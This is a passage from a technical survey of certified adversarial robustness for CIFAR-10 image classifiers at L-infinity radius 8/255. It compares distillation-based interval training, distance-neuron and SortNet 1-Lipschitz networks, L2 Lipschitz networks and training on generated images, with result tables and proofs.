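and penalises the squared distance from tᵢ to whichever end is farther away. It sums this penalty over all the features, multiplies it by 5/512 and adds it to the CC-IBP loss with the same α. When α is small, the student mainly has to match the teacher on attacked images. When α is large, its whole interval has to stay close to the teacher's value.

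AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June, matches the teacher's class probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x ) + α · L_IBP,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. Melis and colleagues show that the first term trains the student in the same way as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. If the teacher gives a picture 60 per cent for cat and 30 per cent for dog, the student's ideal margin between the two is log(0.6/0.3), about 0.69. With an ordinary label the ideal margin is infinite, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. AD-CERT is not expressive in the strict sense, because at α = 0 its loss differs from the usual loss at the attacked image.

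The results at 8/255 are averages over several runs. The ± shows a 95 per cent confidence interval in De Palma's figures and the variation between runs in those of Melis and colleagues.

| Source | Method | Runs | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CC-IBP | 6 | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 36.06 ± 0.42 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
| De Palma | CC-Dist | 6 | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 36.40 ± 0.35 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
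| Melis and colleagues | MTL-IBP | 3 | 53.54 ± 0.68 | 35.42 ± 0.30 | 35.05 ± 0.90 |
| Melis and colleagues | CC-Dist | 3 | 53.73 ± 0.54 | 35.67 ± 0.28 | 34.68 ± 0.32 |
| Melis and colleagues | AD-CERT | 3 | 53.76 ± 0.09 | 36.75 ± 0.07 | 35.78 ± 0.15 |

In De Palma's experiments, CC-Dist raised clean accuracy by about one point over CC-IBP, but its 0.16-point gain in certified accuracy is well within the uncertainty. Adding the same kind of distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP left their certified accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. At 2/255, by contrast, CC-Dist made statistically significant gains over CC-IBP in clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

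The evidence for a gain in certified accuracy is stronger for AD-CERT. Its best network reached 35.84 per cent, compared with 35.41 per cent for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*. Its three runs varied little, and their average was about 0.7 points higher than MTL-IBP's in the same software, although the MTL-IBP runs varied by more than 0.7 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

The comparison with CC-Dist is less certain. Melis and colleagues measured a lower certified accuracy for CC-Dist than De Palma did, and they accept that further tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap. AD-CERT's certified accuracy also varied with the teacher, from 35.21 to 35.84 per cent across four teachers, and the headline figure comes from the best of them.

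It is unclear how much of the gain depends on the teacher's robustness. With a teacher that had no adversarial training, AD-CERT certified 35.37 per cent, compared with 34.80 for CC-IBP, which has no teacher. AD-CERT thus kept about half of its advantage over CC-IBP. These are single runs, but they suggest that learning from graded probabilities instead of fixed labels may itself help.

Melis and colleagues limit their claim of the best certified accuracy to ReLU networks. Their table lists SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz architecture, at 40.39 per cent, more than four points above AD-CERT, so their conclusion that AD-CERT outperforms all earlier methods on all five benchmarks is too strong.

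### Why the radius matters

The best settings at each radius help explain why attacks gain so little at 8/255. De Palma used the following weights for the interval part of each loss. For SABR, the weight is the relative size λ of the small box.

| Method | Weight at 2/255 | Weight at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| CC-IBP | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| SABR | 0.01 | 0.7 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP is almost pure adversarial training. The interval loss has a weight of 0.4 per cent, which is enough to make the network's robustness provable but constrains its parameters fairly little. At 8/255, the interval loss has to have half the weight, and because it is also the larger loss, it contributes more than half of the sum. The resulting network is close to an ordinary IBP network, so it is not surprising that it certifies about as many images.

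A larger radius needs more interval training because it loosens the bounds. With the same weights, every first-layer unit's interval is four times as wide at 8/255 as at 2/255. Mao and colleagues also conclude that networks need stronger restrictions to remain certifiable under large perturbations. They searched for the best α in MTL-IBP between 0.01 and 0.05 at 2/255, but between 0.4 and 0.6 at 8/255.

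Complete verification also recovers far more missing proofs at 2/255 than at 8/255. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published settings at 2/255, CROWN certified 46.29 per cent of the images, whereas the original SABR paper reported 62.84 per cent with a complete verifier. At 8/255 the difference was only 0.7 points. Leaving the bounds loose in exchange for better accuracy is therefore worthwhile at 2/255 but not at 8/255.

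The verification times are consistent with this explanation. On Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks, α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image at 2/255 and 12 seconds at 8/255. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image barely changed most of the CIFAR-10 fronts. Kaulen and colleagues recommend aiming for networks that are quick to verify instead of extending the time limit to certify a few more images.

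The pattern is the same on MNIST at its larger radius, 0.3, where Kaulen and colleagues certified 94.00 per cent of the images with a tuned IBP network and 93.73 per cent with MTL-IBP. They believe that interval-based training has reached a performance barrier on this task.

De Palma suggests that ReLU networks themselves may have fundamental limitations on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, since Lipschitz networks certify more images there and distillation brought no clear gain in certified accuracy. The experiments do not settle this, because nearly all of them used CNN7 and some form of interval bound, so the limit could come from interval training rather than from ReLU networks.

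## How do 1-Lipschitz networks certify in the L-infinity norm?

The networks with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 have an architecture that prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change in any pixel value, whatever the weights are. Certifying an image then requires only its logit margin, which the network computes anyway when it classifies the image. Training uses neither intervals nor attacks. Ordinary layers work poorly in such networks for the L-infinity norm, and the successful designs replace weighted sums with distances or sorted values.

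### From a bounded change to a certificate

A function f is L-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm if, for any two inputs x and x′,

max over j of |f_j(x′) − f_j(x)| ≤ L · max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, and a 1-Lipschitz network has a constant of at most 1. Its logit margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε anywhere in the box, so certification at 8/255 requires a margin above 16/255. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius for the norm with exponent p as the margin divided by L · 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is 2L in the L-infinity norm and √2 · L in the Euclidean norm, L2.

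A margin gives a certified radius only when the Lipschitz constant is known. Multiplying all ten logits by 100 makes every margin 100 times as large but also multiplies the constant by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified L2 radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

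Ordinary feed-forward networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is hard. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, and most estimates rely on this rule. For an ordinary network, the product over all layers is usually far too large to certify anything. But if every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, at any depth.

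Certifying an image with a 1-Lipschitz network takes one forward pass. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues timed certification of the whole CIFAR-10 test set on one graphics card. A 1-Lipschitz network took 1.73 seconds, interval bounds took about 4 seconds, and the linear bounds of Wong and Kolter took 7,570 seconds.

### Neurons that measure distance

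The first L-infinity architecture to compete with interval training came from Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*. (Bohang Zhang is the first author of this paper and of its two successors. The Zhang of CROWN-IBP is Huan Zhang.) An ordinary neuron compares its input with its weights by computing a weighted sum. Theirs computes the L-infinity distance between the two and adds a constant b, the bias:

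u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), the weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.8) and the bias is 0.1. The absolute differences between inputs and weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and the output is the largest difference plus the bias, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If each input can change by up to 0.05, the second difference ranges from 0.35 to 0.45 and the other two never exceed 0.35, so the output ranges from 0.45 to 0.55. The output of an ordinary neuron with three weights of 1 could change by up to 0.15 in either direction, because the three input changes add up.

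The general proof takes two steps. If every input moves by at most ε, then for each i

|x′ᵢ − wᵢ| ≤ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + ε.

Taking the largest value on each side gives u(x′) ≤ u(x) + ε. Swapping x and x′ gives u(x) ≤ u(x′) + ε, so the output moves by at most ε. This holds for every neuron in the layer, so each input to the next layer also moves by at most ε. Repeating the argument layer by layer gives the same bound for each logit.

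The proof that the network is 1-Lipschitz depends on the norm. In the L-infinity norm, a layer's change is the largest change in any one neuron, so a layer of 1-Lipschitz neurons is 1-Lipschitz however many neurons it has. A neuron that measures L2 distance also changes by no more than the L2 size of the input change. But if d such neurons all change by that amount, the layer's output changes by √d times as much in the L2 norm. A network of L2-distance neurons is therefore not 1-Lipschitz, even in the L2 norm.

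Distance neurons need no ReLU because the absolute value and maximum are already non-linear. A small distance means a close match, so Zhang and colleagues negate the last layer's outputs to get logits. They prove that a large enough network of these neurons can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set of inputs.

### Gradients that reach only one coordinate

Training is the main difficulty, because each input adjusts only one weight per neuron. In the example, the output depends only on the second difference, 0.4. A small change to the first or third weight has no effect, so the gradients for those weights are 0. The CIFAR-10 network has six fully connected layers with 5,120 neurons in each hidden layer, so each image adjusts one of the 3,072 weights of a first-layer neuron and one of the 5,120 weights of a neuron in a later layer.

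Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore trained with a smoother distance, the Lp norm,

‖x − w‖_p = ( Σ |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p )^(1/p),

which approaches the largest difference as p grows. They typically started with p = 8 and raised it gradually to about 1,000. The size of the gradient for weight i is (|xᵢ − wᵢ| / ‖x − w‖_p)^(p−1). At p = 8, the three weights in the example have gradients of about 0.12, 0.92 and 0.00006, so the first weight now learns as well. At p = 1,000 its gradient is effectively zero again.

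In the first results at 8/255, the distance network had 56.80 per cent clean accuracy and 33.30 per cent certified accuracy, about the same certified accuracy as CROWN-IBP at the time. Adding a small ordinary network with two layers on top raised certified accuracy to 35.42 per cent but lowered clean accuracy to 50.80 per cent. Certifying the combined network requires interval bounds again, but only through the top two layers. The bounds start from the outputs of the distance network, each of which can change by at most ε.

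### Why the first training method failed

In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the architecture itself was too weak. They proved that a distance network with just two layers can reach 100 per cent certified accuracy on a dataset at radius r if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. For CIFAR-10 they cite an r of 0.106, more than three times 8/255.

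The proof builds the network by hand. The first layer has one neuron per image in the dataset, with that image as its weights, so it computes the distance from the input to every stored image. The second layer has one neuron per class. Its weight is a large constant C for images of that class and 0 for all others, and its bias is −C. The largest difference then comes from the nearest image of the class, at distance d_min, and the output is

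(C − d_min) − C = −d_min.

The network predicts the class of the nearest stored image. On a stored image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores −2r or less, so the margin is at least 2r and the certificate holds at radius r. This network memorises its dataset. The theorem does not cover new images, but it shows that the poor results on training images came from the training method.

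The original loss was the hinge loss, max(θ − m(x), 0), which is zero once the margin m(x) reaches a threshold θ. Certification at radius ε = 8/255 needs a margin of 16/255, but Zhang, Cai and colleagues had set θ to 80/255. After training, only 1.62 per cent of the training images had a margin above θ, and even 4,000 epochs left the share below 2.5 per cent. For nearly all images the loss was therefore θ − m(x), so training maximised the average margin regardless of how close each image was to the 16/255 it needed. Lowering θ below about 6ε made certified accuracy worse even on the training images, although lower thresholds should have helped.

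The cause was the Lp norm. If each of d inputs moves by ε, their Lp distance from the weights can change by up to d^(1/p) · ε. With p = 8, that factor is 2.7 for a neuron with 3,072 inputs and 2.9 for one with 5,120. Over the six layers the bound becomes

3,072^(1/8) × 5,120^(5/8) ≈ 568.

Early in training, then, the network was up to 568-Lipschitz, and experiments showed that this bound was fairly tight. At 568, a margin of 80/255 guarantees a radius of only 0.07/255. The network could easily reach the threshold without becoming robust, after which the hinge loss no longer increased the margin. The margins shrank sharply as p rose, and by then the gradients were too sparse to restore them.

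### From cross-entropy to clipped hinge loss

Zhang and colleagues kept the architecture and the growing p, and changed only the loss:

loss = λ · CE(s · f(x)) + min( max(1 − m(x)/θ, 0), 1 ).

The first term is cross-entropy on the logits multiplied by a learned scale s. Cross-entropy has no threshold, so it keeps enlarging the margin however large the Lipschitz constant is. The scale is necessary because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its outputs. If the correct class leads all nine rivals by exactly 16/255, the cross-entropy without scaling is 2.25, hardly better than the 2.30 from guessing. With s = 100 it is 0.02. Scaling all logits equally doesn't change the prediction, so the scale can be dropped after training.

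The second term is a clipped hinge loss. It is 0 for images whose margin is at least θ and rises to 1 as the margin falls to 0. It stays at 1 for misclassified images, so they contribute no gradient to this term. Zhang and colleagues reason that an image the network still gets wrong late in training is unlikely to become robust, so training should focus on images the network already classifies correctly. The weight λ on the cross-entropy term shrinks towards zero as p grows, so cross-entropy dominates while the network is far from 1-Lipschitz, and the hinge loss dominates once margins correspond to valid certificates.

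At 8/255, certified accuracy rose from 33.30 to 40.06 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80 to 54.30. At 16/255, where the old loss had done worst, certified accuracy rose from 19.28 to 29.04 per cent. On the training images, the best threshold moved close to 2ε, the value expected from theory, and the highest certified accuracy rose by about 10 points. The figures are medians of eight runs, so they are more reliable than the single best runs common in interval training. They also depend little on tuning, since all 20 combinations of starting and final λ gave more than 39 per cent on the test set.

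This was about five points higher than the accuracy of the best interval-trained network of the time. The gain over the earlier distance network came entirely from training, so an architecture's weak results may be due more to the optimiser than to the architecture itself.

### Why ordinary layers fail in this norm

For years, 1-Lipschitz networks built from ordinary layers performed poorly in the L-infinity norm. When each input changes by up to ε, a weighted sum can change by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. A layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz only if each neuron's absolute weights add up to at most 1. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues call a network with such layers and any 1-Lipschitz activation a standard Lipschitz network, and prove that it performs poorly even on simple logical functions.

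When inputs consist of d values that are each 0 or 1, any two different inputs are at an L-infinity distance of 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is 1-Lipschitz, therefore achieves a certified radius of 1/2 on any dataset of such inputs. But if the label depends only on how many of the values are 1, as in OR (at least one) or AND (all of them), and is not the same for every input, there is a dataset with these labels on which no standard Lipschitz network achieves a certified radius above 1/(2d).

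For OR, a short argument gives this bound. Let 0 be the input with only zeros, and eᵢ the input with a single 1 in position i. OR has to separate 0 from each of the d inputs eᵢ. For any unit z in the network, add up the changes |z(eᵢ) − z(0)| over all i:

- For a single input value the total is 1, because only one of the eᵢ changes it.
- A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot have a larger total than the largest total among its inputs, and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot increase the total.
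- Each of the two logits therefore has a total of at most 1, and their difference has a total of at most 2.

If the network classifies all these inputs correctly with a margin of at least m, the difference between the logits must change by at least 2m between 0 and each eᵢ. These d changes total at least 2md, so m is at most 1/d. The certified radius is half the margin, so it is at most 1/(2d).

At a radius of 8/255, this rules out OR over 16 or more values. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the largest possible radius is about 0.00016, nearly 200 times smaller than 8/255. A neuron whose weights add up to 1 can average many inputs or follow one of them closely, but it cannot respond fully to whichever input changes.

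Zhang and colleagues extend the result to continuous inputs through order statistics, which are the largest value in a list of d values, the second largest, and so on. The largest value generalises OR and the smallest generalises AND. Every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz, because if no value moves by more than ε, neither does the k-th largest. Yet a standard Lipschitz network approximating any of them has an error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some point with values between 0 and 1. The constant function 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, so for large d the network's worst-case error can be only slightly smaller than a constant's.

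The theorem holds for every 1-Lipschitz activation, including those such as the absolute value that don't weaken the gradient as it passes back through the network. The problem must therefore come from the constraint on the weights. Anil, Lucas and Grosse had instead attributed it to activations such as ReLU, which do weaken the gradient.

### Sorting in pairs and measuring distances

Anil and colleagues had proposed a solution, GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the values within each group, so it computes order statistics directly. Sorting large groups is slow and makes training harder, so in practice researchers use groups of two. This version, MaxMin, replaces each pair of values with its maximum and minimum.

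Comparing values only in pairs seriously restricts a MaxMin network. Finding the largest of d values this way takes about log₂ d rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with M layers cannot approximate any order statistic if M is at most log₂ d rounded up, however wide the network is. For 3,072 inputs, a network needs at least 13 layers. Earlier experiments used no more than four because deeper MaxMin networks are difficult to train. With four layers and 3,072 inputs, the error at the worst point is at least 0.4987.

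Arbitrary Boolean functions need far more depth, in proportion to d. Zhang and colleagues show that, when representing Boolean functions, a MaxMin network can do no more than a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each. A circuit with M layers and one output has at most 2^(M+1) − 1 gates. But Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that most Boolean functions of d variables need on the order of 2^d/d gates, so M must grow at least in proportion to d.

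Distance networks need only two layers for any Boolean function or order statistic. If every weight of a neuron is −c and its bias is also −c, for a large c, the output is

max over i of |xᵢ + c| − c = max over i of xᵢ,

which is OR for inputs of 0 and 1. Changing one weight to 1 + c makes the neuron use 1 − xᵢ instead of xᵢ, which is NOT. AND follows from these, because "x₁ and x₂" is the same as "not (not x₁ or not x₂)". Every Boolean function can be written as an OR of ANDs, so the first layer computes the negation of each AND, and the second layer negates these values and takes their OR. The theorem sets no limit on the width of the network, however. A function such as parity, whether the number of 1s is odd, needs 2^(d−1) ANDs in this form.

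It is uncertain how much these theorems explain about photographs, since no one has shown that recognising a cat involves an OR over thousands of pixels. The best support comes from MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. At radius 0.3, a MaxMin network had 97.0 per cent clean accuracy but 2.0 per cent certified accuracy, while the first distance network certified 92.64 per cent. The two architectures are also trained differently, so expressive power may not account for the whole difference.

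However, *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) found that distance networks did no better than chance at telling CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, and questioned whether they suit demanding vision tasks. That failure probably reflects the difficulty of training them, since the same architecture classifies more than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly on the full ten-class task.

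### SortNet

SortNet combines the two approaches. Each unit first adds its own list of biases to its inputs, applies an activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum:

u(x) = wᵀ sort( σ(x + b) ), with Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1.

Adding biases leaves the differences between two inputs unchanged, and the activation, the sorting and the weighted sum cannot increase the largest difference. SortNet is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm. Its weights are restricted as in a standard Lipschitz network, but each weight applies to a rank instead of a position, so a weight of 1 on the first rank always selects the largest input.

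With that choice of weights and the absolute value as activation, the unit computes the largest |xᵢ + bᵢ|. This is a distance neuron with weights −bᵢ, so distance networks are a special case of SortNet. GroupSort networks are also a special case of SortNet.

Sorting 5,120 values for every neuron would make training far too slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid the sorting by fixing the weights as a geometric series, wₖ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. During training, each neuron sets each input to zero with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the results. This resembles dropout, a common method that randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting. The largest value is kept with probability 1 − ρ. The second largest becomes the maximum if it is kept and the largest is not, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. In general, the kth largest becomes the maximum with probability wₖ. The average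 result is therefore exactly the weighted sum, because taking absolute values ensures that no value is negative.

For the differences in the earlier example, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the sorted sum with ρ = 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.2875. Instead of computing this sum, training randomly drops differences and takes the largest one left, such as 0.4 or 0.3. The sorted sum is the average of these maxima. When the largest difference is dropped, the gradient goes to the next largest, so more weights are updated. With ρ = 0, nothing is dropped and the unit is an ordinary distance neuron.

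The table shows the results at 8/255 without generated images. MLP stands for the small ordinary network placed on top.

| Network | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance network, hinge loss | 56.80 | 36.19 | 33.30 |
| Distance network with MLP | 50.80 | 36.51 | 35.42 |
| Distance network, new loss | 54.30 | 41.84 | 40.06 |
| SortNet | 54.84 | 41.50 | 40.39 |
| SortNet with MLP | 54.13 | 41.58 | 39.99 |

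SortNet's lead over the retrained distance network is only 0.33 points. Some of this lead may come from a favourable run, because the distance network's figure is a median, while Zhang and colleagues report SortNet's median separately from its main result. They report a large gain from using ρ above 0 when they train both networks in the same way, without additional tricks. But most of the progress since the first distance network came from the new loss.

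Of the 14.45 points between SortNet's clean and certified accuracy, 13.34 come from images for which PGD finds an adversarial example. Only 1.11 points remain undecided, although the certificate only compares the margin with 16/255. A perfect verifier could therefore raise SortNet's certified accuracy to at most 41.50 per cent. Training with generated images later raised it to 41.78 per cent.

SortNet beats interval training only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its best version certifies 56.94 per cent, against about 65 per cent for interval training combined with attacks. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 the figures are 18.18 and 30.67 per cent, and on MNIST interval training is slightly ahead at both usual radii. The interval-trained networks have had several more years of tuning, but the pattern fits what Zhang and colleagues observed earlier with distance networks. They suggest that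 certification at a very small radius makes little use of the Lipschitz property, while problems with optimisation and generalisation remain.

All the CIFAR-10 networks in the table are fully connected. They lack the convolutional layers that are standard in image recognition, which build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Zhang and colleagues list convolutional versions as an open direction, along with learning ρ or the rank weights instead of fixing them.

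### Why progress in the L2 norm does not carry over

Most research on Lipschitz networks concerns the L2 norm, where certified accuracy is much higher. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares many such networks on CIFAR-10 at the three usual L2 radii. The table lists four of them, with parameter counts in millions.

| Network | Size | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
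|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

An L2 radius of 36/255 allows much less change than an L-infinity radius of 8/255, even though the number is larger, because it limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If all 3,072 values change equally, each can move by at most 36/255 divided by √3,072, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one step on the original brightness scale. An L2 certificate at 108/255 covers an L-infinity box of radius 1.95/255.

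Conversely, an L2 certificate that covers the whole box at 8/255 has to reach its corners, at a distance of

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, or about 443/255.

This radius is about twelve times the usual benchmark of 36/255 and four times the largest radius in the table, 108/255. The biggest LipNeXt network loses about 13 points of certified accuracy for every additional 36/255, and the corners are more than nine such steps beyond 108/255. Training for a larger radius would slow the decline but also lower clean accuracy, as the AOL row suggests.

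A network can be robust throughout the L-infinity box even if its certified L2 ball does not reach the corners, so an L2 network could in principle be more robust to L-infinity changes than its certificate shows. But *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BRONet with 81.6 per cent clean accuracy and 70.6 per cent certified accuracy at L2 radius 36/255 keeps only 21.0 per cent accuracy under an L-infinity attack at 8/255. No proof could certify this network above that figure, which is about half of what SortNet certifies.

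The methods for building L2 networks do not transfer either. They rely on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and so preserve its L2 length exactly. A layer with such a matrix is 1-Lipschitz without shrinking any differences between inputs. Brau and colleagues sort the many variants by how they keep the matrices orthogonal:

- Parseval networks add a penalty to the loss, which brings the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee it.
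- Most newer layers compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix. BRONet, for example, uses I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, a reflection determined by a learned matrix V.
- LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training step so that they remain orthogonal.

Rotating a perturbation can increase its L-infinity norm. Rotating (ε, ε) by 45 degrees gives (√2 · ε, 0), whose largest entry is 41 per cent bigger, and in d dimensions the norm can grow by a factor of up to √d. The only square matrices that preserve the L-infinity norm of every vector reorder the entries and flip some of their signs, which leaves almost nothing to learn. All other square matrices that are 1-Lipschitz in this norm shrink some vectors.

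Zhang and colleagues also note that MaxMin is strictly more expressive than the absolute value in the L-infinity norm, but not in the L2 norm. Their impossibility theorems do not apply to L2, and experiments suggest that L2 networks may be expressive enough, although nobody has proved it. Randomized smoothing is also more limited in the L-infinity norm, where the largest radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of pixels, d, grows.

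LipNeXt shows how far L2 networks now scale. Each training step multiplies its orthogonal matrices by a nearly orthogonal matrix computed from the first few terms of a series, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. In place of convolutions, each block shifts some of its features to neighbouring positions in the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves the L2 norm only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

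This design trains stably at one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the larger network has 57.0 per cent clean accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255. At a radius of 1, a separately trained network has 22.4 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 14.2 per cent for an earlier, far smaller architecture. Certified accuracy was still rising with size in most of the tests. No comparable scaling study exists for L-infinity networks, although a SortNet that took about four times as much computation to train did slightly better on both TinyImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet.

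### L-infinity results since 2024

No architecture published since 2024 appears to have beaten SortNet at 8/255. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers ten years of work on Lipschitz networks and includes no new design for the L-infinity norm.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses L-infinity bounds to build test problems for verifiers, with answers known in advance. It constructs convolutional networks in which each of D blocks multiplies L-infinity distances by at most λ < 1. A change of ε in the image then changes the features by at most λ^D · ε, up to a constant for the first layer. The method gives the correct class a large enough lead on one particular image to guarantee that the network is robust there. These networks are not meant to recognise photographs.

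*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) instead uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to compute tighter Lipschitz bounds for whole GroupSort networks. The usual approach converts an L2 bound and loses precision. Bounds on a whole network could matter for certified accuracy, because the impossibility theorems of Zhang and colleagues apply only to networks in which every layer is 1-Lipschitz. They expect that a careful bound on the whole network could avoid those limits, but certification would then take more than one forward pass.

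## How much does generated data help?

Training partly on generated images has raised the record certified accuracy at 8/255 by 1.39 points, from 40.39 to 41.78 per cent. One network in the same experiments gained 5.28 points, but mainly because it does unusually badly without the extra images. All the published evidence at this radius appears to come from Altstidl and colleagues, who mostly tested 1-Lipschitz networks.

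### The experiments

The images come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Zekai Wang and other researchers had trained the model on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used its output for adversarial training. The generated images are therefore new variations on those photographs.

Altstidl and colleagues used sets of 50,000 to 10 million generated images. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, 35,000 generated and 15,000 real, so the extra images made training much less repetitive without lengthening it. Over 6,000 epochs, training only on real images uses each one 6,000 times. With 10 million generated images, training uses each real image about 1,800 times and each generated one about 21 times.

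The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy for the two L-infinity architectures, the distance network and SortNet. "Dropout" means SortNet randomly ignored 85 per cent of each neuron's inputs during training (ρ = 0.85), and "no dropout" means it ignored none (ρ = 0).

| Generated images | Distance network, 800 epochs | Distance network, 1,600 epochs | SortNet, dropout, 3,000 epochs | SortNet, dropout, 6,000 epochs | SortNet, no dropout, 3,000 epochs | SortNet, no dropout, 6,000 epochs |
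|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 / 34.25 | 57.19 / 34.00 | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.36 / 39.05 | 56.09 / 37.44 | 54.81 / 36.50 |
| 1 million | 61.04 / 36.98 | 62.02 / 37.53 | 52.50 / 41.23 | 52.41 / 40.70 | 54.28 / 41.51 | 54.72 / 41.76 |
| 5 million | 60.35 / 36.00 | 61.39 / 37.20 | 52.78 / 40.35 | 52.57 / 40.23 | 54.36 / 41.71 | 54.36 / 41.52 |
| 10 million | 60.64 / 36.30 | 61.40 / 37.03 | 53.29 / 41.32 | 53.09 / 40.65 | 54.18 / 41.41 | 54.75 / 41.78 |

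Each result comes from a single run because one run took a day or two on a graphics card. Altstidl and colleagues warn that small changes, even a different random seed, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

### What the gain is measured from

The 5.28-point gain is the difference between 36.50 and 41.78 per cent in the last column, but 36.50 is the lowest SortNet result in the table. Without generated images, removing dropout lowers certified accuracy by more than two points, and doubling the training time lowers it by almost one more. With dropout and 3,000 epochs, SortNet reached 39.72 per cent on real images alone, which reduces the gain to 2.06 points. Its original paper reported 40.39 per cent, which reduces the gain to 1.39.

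The gain of 1.39 points is probably real, though it is not much larger than the variation between runs. The six SortNets trained without dropout on at least a million generated images all reached certified accuracies between 41.41 and 41.78 per cent. Their average, 41.6 per cent, is 1.2 points above the published result.

Altstidl and colleagues' largest reported gain, 8.08 points for SortNet on CIFAR-100, has the same weakness. They ran SortNet on that dataset only without dropout, so its starting point of 9.20 per cent may also be unusually low.

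Generated images raised the distance network's certified accuracy to 37.53 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues had already certified 40.06 per cent with the same architecture and no extra images, probably because they had replaced the older hinge loss. The baseline of Altstidl and colleagues, at 57.34 per cent clean and 34.25 per cent certified accuracy, is close to the result with the hinge loss. Altstidl and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the new loss, but for the distance network they appear to link to the code released with SortNet, so they may have trained it without that loss.

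The SortNet results also suggest that the training method is responsible. According to Zhang and colleagues, SortNet with ρ = 0 can reduce to a distance network, and Altstidl and colleagues gave both networks six layers and a width of 5,120. The "no dropout" and distance-network columns therefore seem to show nearly the same architecture trained in two ways. Their best results differ by 3.2 points on real images and by 4.3 points with generated ones. If the architectures do match, a distance network in effect holds the record at 8/255. Nobody seems to have tried generated images with the loss that gave 40.06 per cent.

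### Closing the gap between training and test accuracy

Altstidl and colleagues explain the benefit through the generalisation gap, which they define as clean accuracy on the training images minus clean accuracy on the test images. A large gap means the network has learned peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Dropout and other regularisation methods reduce the gap by making it harder for the network to memorise individual images, but they also make it harder to learn useful detail.

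After 3,000 epochs on real images, SortNet's gap was 4.16 points with dropout and 12.89 points without. Generated images nearly closed the gap, because a network can hardly memorise a million images when it sees each one far less often. They also made dropout unnecessary. At 6,000 epochs, removing dropout lowered the best certified accuracy by 2.55 points on real images but raised it by 1.08 points with generated ones.

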